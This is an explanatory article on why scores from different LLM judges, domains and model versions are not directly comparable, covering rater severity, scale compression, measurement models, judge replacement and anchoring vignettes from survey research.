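# Making LLM-as-judge scores comparable across judges, domains and model generations

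## Why can't scores from different LLM judges be compared directly?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a piece of code. A person supplies the criteria, and the judge returns a score or a verdict. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. Developers now use LLM judges to run benchmarks, filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision.

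"Judge" here means the model, prompt, rubric and decoding settings (such as how randomly the model picks each next word) taken together. Changing any of these gives a different judge, and even a change that looks trivial can affect the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the scoring range, keeping the model, criteria and graded answers the same. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, GPT-5-mini gave an average score of 97.4 when grading from 0 to 5 and 93.3 when grading from 0 to 10, with both converted to a 0–100 scale.

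### Scores, choices and rubrics

A judge can grade one output at a time or choose between two. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call the first method pointwise scoring: the judge rates a text on a scale from 1 to some maximum. In pairwise ranking, the judge picks the better of two texts, usually twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. Coarse pointwise scales produce many ties, which hide slight preferences. Pairwise ranking can put A above B but, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, it cannot record that both are bad. Determining whether an output is good enough therefore requires a scale.

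The choice of judge still matters in pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models decide 4,000 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, each of which a human user had already voted on, and ranked nine systems from each judge's verdicts. Agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. With only nine systems, the rankings alone could not show whether a judge's disagreements with the voters were systematic or random.

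A rubric describes what the scores mean. A typical one, from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), uses a scale from 0 to 5. A score below 1 means unacceptable, 3 up to 4 means good, and 4 up to 5 means very good, with 4.0 as the acceptance mark. The rubric limits the judge's discretion, but the judge still has to decide where good ends and very good begins, and two judges with the same rubric can decide differently.

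### From quality to score

Measurement researchers describe this using an output's latent quality, which is its unobserved level of the graded property before any judge scores it. If we picture latent quality as a position on a line from 0 to 10, a judge with a five-point scale divides the line at four thresholds, the quality levels at which the judge moves from one score to the next.

Suppose judge A has its thresholds at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and judge B has its thresholds at 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5. Both score three outputs whose qualities are 5, 6.5 and 8.5. Assume that each judge's perceived quality, meaning whatever internal estimate the score depends on, is correct for all three. Judge A gives scores of 3, 4 and 5, while judge B gives 2, 3 and 4. Their scores differ only because of scale use, the way each judge turns perceived quality into a score. With A as the reference, B is more severe,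 meaning that it tends to give the same outputs lower scores.

If B's thresholds were instead 0.5, 1, 4.5 and 9, all three outputs would get a 4. This is scale compression, where a judge uses a narrow part of its scale and real differences in quality produce little or no difference in score. B's average would be 4, the same as A's, so comparing averages would not reveal the compression.

Real judges are noisier than this, so the usual models work with probabilities. One of them is the graded response model, which Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply to LLM judges. It gives the probability that output $j$, with latent quality $\theta_j$, receives a score of at least $k$:

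$$P(Y_j \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha(\theta_j - \beta_k))}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, the quality at which an output has an even chance of reaching that score. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the probability rises around the threshold, so a judge with $\alpha$ near zero scores almost at random. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits a version of this model in which every judge has its own thresholds and its own $\alpha$, and concludes that the same raw rating from two judges can indicate different levels of quality.

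A simpler alternative, the many-facet Rasch model, uses one number to describe how a rater uses the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a form in which the log-odds of a rating of $c+1$ rather than $c$ are $\theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$, where $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of getting high scores on dimension $d$ (coherence, say), and $\tau_c$ is a threshold common to all raters in the model. A stricter rater shifts every threshold up by the same amount, so the spacing between thresholds is the same for all raters. This version can therefore represent the first judge B, but not the compressed one.

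Two judges can also disagree about the outputs themselves, for instance if one values originality and the other sound evidence. Their scores would then differ even if they used the scale identically, and no adjustment of the scale could reconcile them. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a grader that is always 0.3 points too low, which simple addition corrects, from one that puts the students in the wrong order, which has no such easy remedy.

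### Three comparisons and what goes wrong in each

Two teams working in the same domain might grade their chatbots with different judges, A and B, and list the average scores on one leaderboard. In the example above, the chatbot graded by A would score a full point higher even if the two were equally good. A somewhat better system can therefore rank below a worse one just because its judge was stricter. A larger test set doesn't fix the ranking, because it reduces random error but not the difference in severity between the judges.

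When one judge scores two domains, the pass mark is usually what fails to carry over. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared judges with workers experienced in the relevant occupation, who rated AI-written responses on a nine-point scale where 7 meant just usable without edits. In one pair of tasks, from civil engineering and psychology teaching, a judge ranked the responses to each task in exactly the workers' order. Yet the judge's average score was higher than the workers' on one task and lower on the other, and on one task the majority verdict flipped between acceptable and not acceptable. A cut-off of 7 was in effect a different standard in each task, and adding the same constant to all the judge's scores would have improved one average while making the other worse. Each response was rated by only one worker, so the mismatch may be partly due to the workers' ratings.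 More fundamentally, quality in civil engineering and quality in psychology teaching may not be comparable on a single scale.

The third comparison, between an old judge and its replacement, matters when scores are tracked over time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a score can change while the responses stay fixed, because the evaluator has changed. If a school tracked its pupils' writing with an LLM grader, such a change would look like a change in the pupils. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, calculated that switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 partway through would show a decline of 133 points on a 1000-point essay scale with no true change in the writing. A new judge can also differ in more than severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish a shift in the scale's origin from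 a change in the order of the outputs and from a loss of resolution, which is extreme compression. They recommend recalibrating after a shift in origin, rescoring the outputs after a change in order, and withholding the new judge if it has lost resolution.

### Why correlation with human scores does not settle it

The customary way to validate a judge is to compare its scores with human scores on the same outputs, and the customary statistic is a correlation. Pearson's correlation between judge scores $x_i$ and human scores $y_i$ is

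$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Only distances from the mean enter the formula. Add 2 to every judge score and the judge's mean $\bar{x}$ also rises by 2, so each difference $x_i - \bar{x}$ is what it was before, and so is $r$. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing either, because the factor cancels between the top and the bottom. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's are more tolerant still: they use only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves them untouched. (On a real scale with a top score, adding 2 would push some outputs into the ceiling, and the resulting ties could disturb the correlation a little.)

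In an invented example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 7, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. Sunkavalli describes statistics like correlation as "blind to severity by construction". Most of the 33 judge configurations in Lyu and Thompson's study ordered pairs of responses as the workers did at least 60% of the time, but the share of responses that a configuration passed ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

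Other statistics do register an offset. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute gap between judge and human grades alongside the correlations, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders even when its grades are far from theirs. It also checks agreement on pass or fail separately. The intraclass correlation, another common measure of agreement between raters, has one form that measures whether scores are interchangeable and another that measures only whether they are consistent. If a report does not state which form it used, readers cannot tell whether the result could conceal an offset. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, drops when a judge is too harsh, but as Sunkavalli observes, its value does not show whether the judge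 scores 30 points above the human scale or 190 below it.

Correlation is still useful to a researcher who only wants to rank systems and has one judge grade them all, because the order of the scores is most of what matters.

### When one judge can score everything

If a single judge can score every target output (every output whose quality the evaluation sets out to measure) under one setup, differences between judges no longer affect the comparison. If that judge scores two systems one point too low, the error cancels when their scores are subtracted. Evaluators who can use a single judge should do so before trying anything more elaborate. The judge may still compress the scale, prefer the wrong outputs, or apply a pass mark more strictly in one domain than in another.

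Rescoring is often impossible, though, because the old judge may no longer be available. Once OpenAI shuts down a model, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. A customer email posted under the title *Deprecation notice* set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a batch of dated model versions. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Models with downloadable weights are safer because researchers can keep a copy of the exact version.

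The second obstacle is cost. Every time a judge is replaced, someone has to pay for the new one to rescore every archived output. Sunkavalli's study of 2,377 essays and twelve judges took more than 110,000 calls, including repeated gradings and side experiments. Rescoring is also impossible when a paper reported only a system's average score and nobody kept the outputs behind it.

In these cases, it may help to have every judge score a smaller set of anchor items, which are fixed outputs of known or assumed constant quality, so that the judges' scales can be compared. Zhang and Yang used 48 research proposals as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 natural) and had the old and new versions of each judge score them all. If judge B averages one point below judge A on the anchor items, B's greater severity alone would produce a one-point gap between their scores on different systems. Survey researchers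 use anchoring vignettes in the same way to compare people who use a rating scale differently. A retired judge can be compared this way only if someone collected its anchor scores before it was shut down.

### Two other things called "anchor"

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls a judgment towards itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations just after watching a wheel of fortune stop. They guessed 25% if the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% if it stopped at 65. The researchers tested LLM judges for the same effect by adding revision details to the prompt, including an earlier score drawn at random from below the acceptance mark. The average score fell for seven of eight models, by as much as 0.7 points on the 0–5 scale. The experiment did not isolate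 the effect of the earlier score, so the other revision details may have caused some of the drop. An anchor item can bias a judge in the same way if its score is visible in the prompt while the judge grades something else.

"Anchor" can also mean a baseline system in pairwise evaluation. Comparing 22 systems with one another takes 231 pairs, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each system with a single fixed opponent, the anchor, which reduces the number to 21. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as anchors and found that the strongest and weakest worked worst, because an opponent that nearly always wins or nearly always loses gives little information about how the other models compare. This kind of anchor is a system that answers every question in the test, whereas an anchor item is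 a single stored output used to reveal differences between judges.

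## How much do LLM judges differ in their use of a scale?

Differences in scale use are easiest to measure when every judge grades the same outputs. Human raters rarely do, because grading is slow and expensive, but one researcher can have a dozen LLM judges grade thousands of texts several times. Sunkavalli did this for student essays in August 2026, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any scores.

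### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The audit uses 977 Portuguese essays on eight topics, with up to 125 essays per topic. They come from Essay-BR, a public collection of practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM graders score five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so totals run from 0 to 1000. The human scores come from the websites where students submitted their essays, and each essay has only one score, from an unidentified grader. Sunkavalli therefore uses the human scores only to set a zero point for severity.

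The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated essay scoring. Sunkavalli took 350 from each of sets 1, 2, 7 and 8, which have different tasks and scales. Two trained raters scored every ASAP essay independently, so these essays are better suited to comparing judges with people.

Six of the judges were Claude models from Anthropic, three were Nova models from Amazon, two were Llama models from Meta, and the last was Qwen3-32B. For each essay set, the judges used the same rubric and scored each essay three times, with some randomness in decoding. Only eleven graded the English essays, because Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable by then. Replies had a limit of 100 tokens (word fragments), which left no room to reason in writing before scoring. Judges that reason first may behave differently.

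### The many-facet Rasch model

In most human grading, each rater sees only some of the essays, so a low average can mean a severe rater or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates severity and essay quality together, using the overlap between raters to tell them apart. A "facet" is a source of differences in scores. Sunkavalli's version has four facets, namely the essay, the judge, the competency and the grading round:

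$$\log\frac{P(Y_{njdr}=k)}{P(Y_{njdr}=k-1)} = \theta_n - (\alpha_j + \rho_r + \delta_d + \tau_k)$$

Here $Y_{njdr}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ on competency $d$ in grading round $r$. Quality ($\theta_n$), difficulty ($\delta_d$) and the threshold ($\tau_k$) are defined as in the earlier version. Severity is now $\alpha_j$, and $\rho_r$ is any shift between grading rounds. Sunkavalli sets $\alpha$ to zero for the human scores, so a positive $\alpha_j$ means judge $j$ is more severe than the human reference.

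This model measures severity in logits, or log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a severity of 2.34 and Llama 3.3 70B had −0.38, a difference of 2.72. Since $e^{2.72}$ is about 15, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores to the same essay were about 15 times Sonnet's.

The model does not fit these data well. It assumes that the five competency scores vary independently once its terms are accounted for, but each judge's scores were far more correlated than that. Sunkavalli treats the model as a description and checks it against raw averages, which rank the judges in the same order of severity. Raw averages are enough for this comparison because every judge scored every essay.

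### 219 points apart

For the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli reports the following severities and correlations:

| Judge | Average difference from human score (0–1000 scale) | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | .49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 |
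| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges are 219 points apart (95% interval 212 to 226), while all twelve correlations lie between .47 and .56. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 have nearly equal correlations, yet they differ by an average of 44 points on each competency, more than a full step on the rubric. If the websites' graders were unusually generous, every figure in the middle column would shift by the same amount and the 219-point spread would not change.

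Rewording the rubric in Portuguese left the judges' order of severity nearly unchanged (Kendall's tau of .89). In English, tau was only .56, so which judges rank as severe depends partly on the wording. Randomness in decoding mattered much less. Among the eleven judges still available, turning it off moved no judge's average by more than 9 points.

Sunkavalli also broke down the variance in the Portuguese totals by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% and differences between topics for 3.5%. The judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7%, and adding a constant to each judge's scores could remove at most this part. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and 1.0% from judges being harsher on some topics than others. The remaining 7.8% was variation between repeated gradings by the same judge. Averaging several gradings reduces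 only this last part, so it doesn't correct a judge's severity. The percentages depend on the sample, which Sunkavalli stratified by human score.

On the English essays, the LLM judges differed much more than the human raters did. In each set, the two trained raters' averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, whereas the harshest and most lenient judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of eleven judges tend to lie further apart than any two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the human one. That multiple is imprecise because each set had only two raters, but the human gaps were similarly small in all four sets.

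Every judge was harsher than the human raters on all four English sets, but LLMs are not harsh raters in general. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hate speech using a ten-question survey. They placed the LLMs on a Rasch scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 human annotators. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning here that they rated the comments as more hateful.

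Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the answer options did not always work as a scale. Each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but the estimated thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The LLMs still agreed closely with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so raters can agree even when a scale does not work properly.

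### Is severity a constant offset?

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that it may be unrealistic to assume each rater is equally severe on everything they grade, and scores on the Portuguese essays suggest the same. When Sunkavalli sorted the essays by human score, the judges averaged 62 points above the human graders on the weakest fifth and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth, which looks like strong scale compression.

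Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. Suppose two essays both deserve 600, but the human grader happens to give one 700 and the other 500. A judge that gives both 600 will look 100 points too harsh on the first and 100 points too generous on the second. Sorting essays by an error-prone score puts overmarked ones in the top group and undermarked ones in the bottom group, so a second measurement of either group will tend to fall closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

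The English essays allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's score but compared the judges with the second rater. The first rater's errors still affect which group an essay lands in, but they have no bearing on the second rater's score, so they cannot create the false pattern. The results differed from set to set:

| ASAP set | Gap between the two human raters (% of range) | Gap between harshest and most lenient judge (% of range) | Compression, tested with two raters |
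|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 33 | Present for all 11 judges (median slope −0.72, score range of 5) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 22 | Absent |
| 7 | 0.8 | 15 | Present for all 11 judges (median slope −3.28, score range of 12) |
| 8 | 1.0 | 23 | Reversed (median slope +2.04, score range of 25) |

A negative slope means that judges became harsher, relative to the second rater, as essay quality rose. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater with the second in the same way. The slopes were positive on sets 1 and 7, so regression to the mean cannot explain the judges' negative slopes. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges were relatively harsher on the weaker essays. Sunkavalli describes the analysis as exploratory and treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

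If a judge really does compress the scale, adding the same constant to every score cannot correct it. Adding the average shortfall would still leave the best essays' scores too low and push the weakest essays' scores even further above their human scores.

Other essay studies have found compression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures how much a judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one level. The slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, with Gemini the highest. Errors in the human scores also flatten the slope, so a slope below 1 does not prove compression. For comparison, predicting one human rater's score from the other's gave a slope of 0.50. By this measure, Gemini was only somewhat more compressed than a human rater, while the judge with the lowest slope was much more compressed. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the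 judges' slopes use a less noisy human score.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), the models gave an average score of 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters scored 1. Regression to the mean could explain part of this narrowing. One model, Kimi K2.6, had an average error of just −0.01 because its errors at the two ends of the scale cancelled out.

### Order and level in workplace tasks

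Lyu and Thompson examined the difference between ordering responses correctly and scoring them at the right level. They tested 33 judge configurations on 4,501 workers' ratings, taken from an existing survey of 45,796. The configurations cover six model families and vary in prompting, fine-tuning and whether the judge saw one response at a time or several together. Many share an underlying model, so they are not 33 independent judges.

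On the nine-point scale, 29 configurations scored below the workers on average and four scored above them. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 3.23 points lower than the workers, while a fine-tuned version of Qwen averaged 1.21 points higher. Yet the two ordered pairs of responses almost equally well, with accuracies of 59.5% and 59.6% (counting a tie as half right). Across the configurations with nearly complete data, accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with average error (−.22), so an evaluator can infer little about a judge's severity from how well it orders responses.

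A judge can closely match the workers' average score and still pass many more responses. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average error of any judge, scoring only 0.12 points above the workers, but it passed 78.4% of responses while the workers passed 61.1%. Its scores clustered near the pass mark, so scoring slightly higher moved many responses across it.

The setup also affected the fine-tuned Qwen model's scores. When it saw worked examples and graded several responses together, its average score went from 1.21 points above the workers' to 0.65 below. Its accuracy at ordering responses to the same task rose to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' fell from .215 to .096. Lyu and Thompson found the same trade-off on a separate set of tasks and workers, but caution that it may be specific to this model.

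These results measure distance from the workers' standard, which may not be the right one. The judges were also not especially good at ordering responses. The best judge with nearly complete data ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for a simple statistical model that used only the words in a response.

### One judge, three scales

Some of the apparent difference between judges may come from the scale they were given. To isolate this effect, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLMs grade 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They converted the scores to a common range and measured how well each judge agreed with itself, using a form of the intraclass correlation that drops when scores differ in level, not just in order.

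If the numbers on the scale made no difference, this coefficient would be close to 1. It averaged .949 for judging whether text was toxic and .958 for moral choices, but only .740 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The judges varied widely on MT-Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B reaching .868 and Mistral 7B only .479. Random decoding may account for some of the inconsistency.

The LLM judges disagreed more on open-ended tasks. For summaries scored on the 0–5 scale, the agreement coefficient was .573 among the LLMs and .930 among twelve graduate students. This coefficient rises with group size, but the reliability of a single rater still comes to about .18 for the LLMs and .53 for the students.

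Li and colleagues also compared the average LLM score with the average student score on 150 items. Agreement was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .840 on 0–100 and .805 on 0–10. They recommend 0–5, although 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. The ranking of scales could easily change, because each benchmark had only 25 items. The safer conclusion is that converting scores from two studies with different scales to a common range is not enough to make them comparable.

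### A different scale or a different idea of quality?

Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement between LLM judges and people. A calibration mismatch is a difference in how they use the scale, and a validity gap is a difference in what they count as quality. The researchers tested seven LLM judges on summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. They first checked whether each judge's measurements stayed stable when they added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the prompt. No judge passed this check on every criterion. On the fluency of summaries, for example, GPT-4o had an instability index of .06, within the limit of .10, while GPT-4o-mini had an index of .60.

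They then used the graded response model to estimate the quality each judge perceived. For each judge, they divided the difference in perceived quality between its typical top-scored and bottom-scored outputs by the same difference for human raters. A ratio above 1 means the judge needs a wider difference in quality than people do to move from the lowest score to the highest. Nearly all the ratios were above 1, and they reached 4.40 for images.

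The ratio alone cannot distinguish the two problems, so Choi and colleagues looked at how each judge's quality estimates changed as human scores rose. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimates also rose, but at different rates, which suggests a calibration mismatch that rescaling could partly fix. Estimates of the visual quality of edited images instead levelled off or fell, which suggests a validity gap, because the judges were apparently responding to something other than what people meant by visual quality.

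The evidence for a shared idea of quality on text tasks is weaker than the rising lines suggest, because the correlations with individual human scores were only about .2 to .5. Random error may explain some of this, but judges and people could also partly disagree about what makes a good text. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* helps check this because its quality estimates account for severity. For 1,600 summaries, the estimates from 17 small open-weight models correlated at .372 with those from human raters. Using only the larger models and expert raters raised the rank correlation to .688, though some disagreement remained.

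### Where severity matters

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity affects which judge an evaluator would choose. Quadratically weighted kappa falls when a judge is too harsh, so a severe judge might rank below a lenient one that is worse at ordering essays. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the Portuguese essays, corrected its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa before and after the correction. Of the 66 pairs of judges, 16 swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029, below the .107 threshold for a meaningful reversal that Sunkavalli set by randomly reassigning the corrections. The planned test therefore found no effect.

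This is weak evidence that severity is harmless when choosing a judge. The top five judges were within .031 of each other before correction, so a reversal too small for the test to detect could change which one came first. The test also concerned the ranking of judges, not the ranking of the essays they graded. When one judge grades every essay, a constant offset leaves the essay ranking largely unchanged.

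Differences in how judges use a scale affect pass marks much more. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on ASAP set 1, a median of 66% of all essays were passed by the second human rater but failed by the judge. Only 4% were passed by the second human rater but failed by the first. In Lyu and Thompson's data, workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 68.7% of occupations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%. Comparisons of averages across different judges or versions are affected just as much.

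An evaluator who wants to report a pass rate should therefore choose a judge by how well it reproduces pass rates. Lyu and Thompson simulated this choice by selecting judges on half the tasks and testing them on the other half. The judge selected for the best ordering missed the workers' pass rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, while the judge selected for the most accurate pass rate missed it by 5.8. Choosing the second judge lowered accuracy on pairs by less than two percentage points.

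## How do anchoring vignettes separate real differences from scale use?

Sunkavalli could compare LLM judges directly because they all graded the same essays. Survey researchers usually can't compare respondents this way. When a survey asks people about their own health, each person rates a different case. If one person answers "good" and another "fair", they may differ in health or in what they mean by "good".

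Taking such answers at face value can reverse a ranking. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its residents report the most illness. Residents of states with short life expectancy and poor medical facilities, such as Bihar, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Self-reports alone would therefore rank Bihar as the healthiest of the three and the United States as the least healthy.

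This problem is called differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people's responses to an item differ in ways that the measured property does not explain. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able students have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Survey researchers had long tried to reduce DIF by making questions more concrete or labelling the ends of the scale. King and colleagues proposed measuring DIF and then correcting for it.

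Anchoring vignettes build on a 1977 model by John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey, who asked voters to place the same political candidates on an issue scale and used the answers to adjust where the voters placed themselves. Candidates are imperfect anchors because they often try to look different to different voters. With vignettes, researchers invent the cases, so they have more control over what respondents see.

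### Rating invented people

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. To measure political efficacy, King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five people who all lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who is meant to have the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks certain to win. Jane, in the middle, has heard the same promise from an opposition party but sees no point in voting for it because she is sure the government will win. Moses, who is meant to have the least say, cannot vote and believes that nobody in government cares.

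Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him. If one respondent gives him "no say at all" and another gives him "little say", the difference must come from scale use or random error, provided that both understood the story in the same way. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, expresses the correction as a subtraction. A self-rating reflects the person's actual level, $A$, plus that person's DIF. The vignette ratings provide an estimate of the DIF, so

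$$(\text{DIF} + A) - \text{DIF} = A$$

The vignettes also define what the survey measures. These five are about influence through elections and officials, so researchers cannot use them to correct answers about other kinds of political influence, which would need their own questions and vignettes.

King and colleagues recommended asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. They also changed the names to suit each respondent's sex and culture where they could, so that respondents would imagine someone like themselves. According to the guide, showing vignettes first would influence the self-rating. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* later treated this influence as a useful way to communicate what the question means. Its experiments also found that asking people to compare themselves directly with a vignette produced inconsistent and less informative answers,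 so it is better to collect the ratings separately.

### The two assumptions

The subtraction works only if a person's DIF is the same in both ratings. King and colleagues call this assumption response consistency. Each respondent must use the answer categories the same way for themselves as for the characters in the vignettes, but different respondents may use them very differently. The assumption would fail if people who felt inferior to the characters set a higher bar for "a lot of say" when rating themselves than when rating the characters.

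When the two kinds of DIF differ, the corrected score is $A + (\text{DIF}_s - \text{DIF}_v)$, where $s$ is the self-rating and $v$ is the vignettes. Suppose someone rates themselves 1 point too low and the vignettes 0.6 points too low. The correction reduces the error from 1 point to 0.4. If the same person rated the vignettes 0.6 points too high, the correction would increase the error to 1.6. The guide argues that corrections will rarely increase the error, because the same person with the same biases gives both ratings. This is reasonable, but it needs testing for each kind of question.

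The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents perceive the same level of the same single property in a given vignette, apart from random error. It would fail if some people read the water stories as being about influence through elections, while others read one of them as being about personal connections. King and colleagues found such a failure when they pretested questions about health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running 20 km must be peculiar or mentally ill, so they judged a 20 km runner less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km. Correcting responses with that vignette would treat a disagreement about the runner as a difference in scale use.

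For a related reason, the guide rules out the method for educational tests. A student's answer to a shared test question depends on what the student knows, so it does not measure DIF alone. An anchor question would work only if all the students had identical knowledge of it.

Researchers can reduce the risk by writing concrete vignettes, pretesting them and interviewing people about how they understood them, but these steps don't guarantee that the assumptions hold. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* later tested both assumptions on older adults in eight African and Asian countries and found violations of both between countries.

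### Placing a self-rating among the vignettes

The simpler of King and colleagues' two methods replaces each self-rating with its position relative to the same person's vignette ratings. Let $y_i$ be respondent $i$'s self-rating and $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iJ}$ the same respondent's ratings of $J$ vignettes, ordered from the lowest level to the highest. If the respondent rates the vignettes in that order without ties, the corrected value is

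$$C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i < z_{i1} \\ 2 & \text{if } y_i = z_{i1} \\ 3 & \text{if } z_{i1} < y_i < z_{i2} \\ \;\vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y_i > z_{iJ} \end{cases}$$

There are $2J+1$ positions because a self-rating can equal the rating of any of the $J$ vignettes or fall in one of the $J+1$ gaps below, between and above those ratings. With Moses, Jane and Alison as the vignettes, there are seven positions.

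Two respondents might both rate themselves 3. If the first rates Moses 2, Jane 4 and Alison 5, that self-rating falls between Moses and Jane, at position 3. If the second rates Moses 1, Jane 2 and Alison 4, it falls between Jane and Alison, at position 5. So despite giving the same self-rating, the first respondent claims less say than Jane and the second claims more.

This recode needs only the two assumptions about vignettes, and none about how efficacy is distributed or which characteristics affect scale use. But it requires every respondent to rate every vignette. The positions are only ordinal, so the distance from 3 to 5 need not equal the distance from 5 to 7, and everyone who ranks above Alison gets a 7, however far above her they are.

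### Ties and reversals

Many respondents give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order. More than one line of the definition can then be true at once, and $C_i$ becomes a range. With two vignettes, the three ratings can be arranged in thirteen ways, four of which produce a range. The table gives an example of each, along with two arrangements where $C_i$ is still a single value despite a tie or reversal.

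| Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Self | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If a respondent's ratings reverse the expected order of two vignettes, a self-rating above or below both still has a single position, but a self-rating between them could belong anywhere and so gives the researcher no information.

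King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for analysing these ranges and for choosing vignettes that produce fewer of them. Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, describe four ways to summarise the corrected answers of a whole sample:

- The researcher can drop everyone whose answer is a range. This is safe only if those people are a random subset of the respondents.
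- Each person can count equally towards every position in their range, as in King and colleagues' original study.
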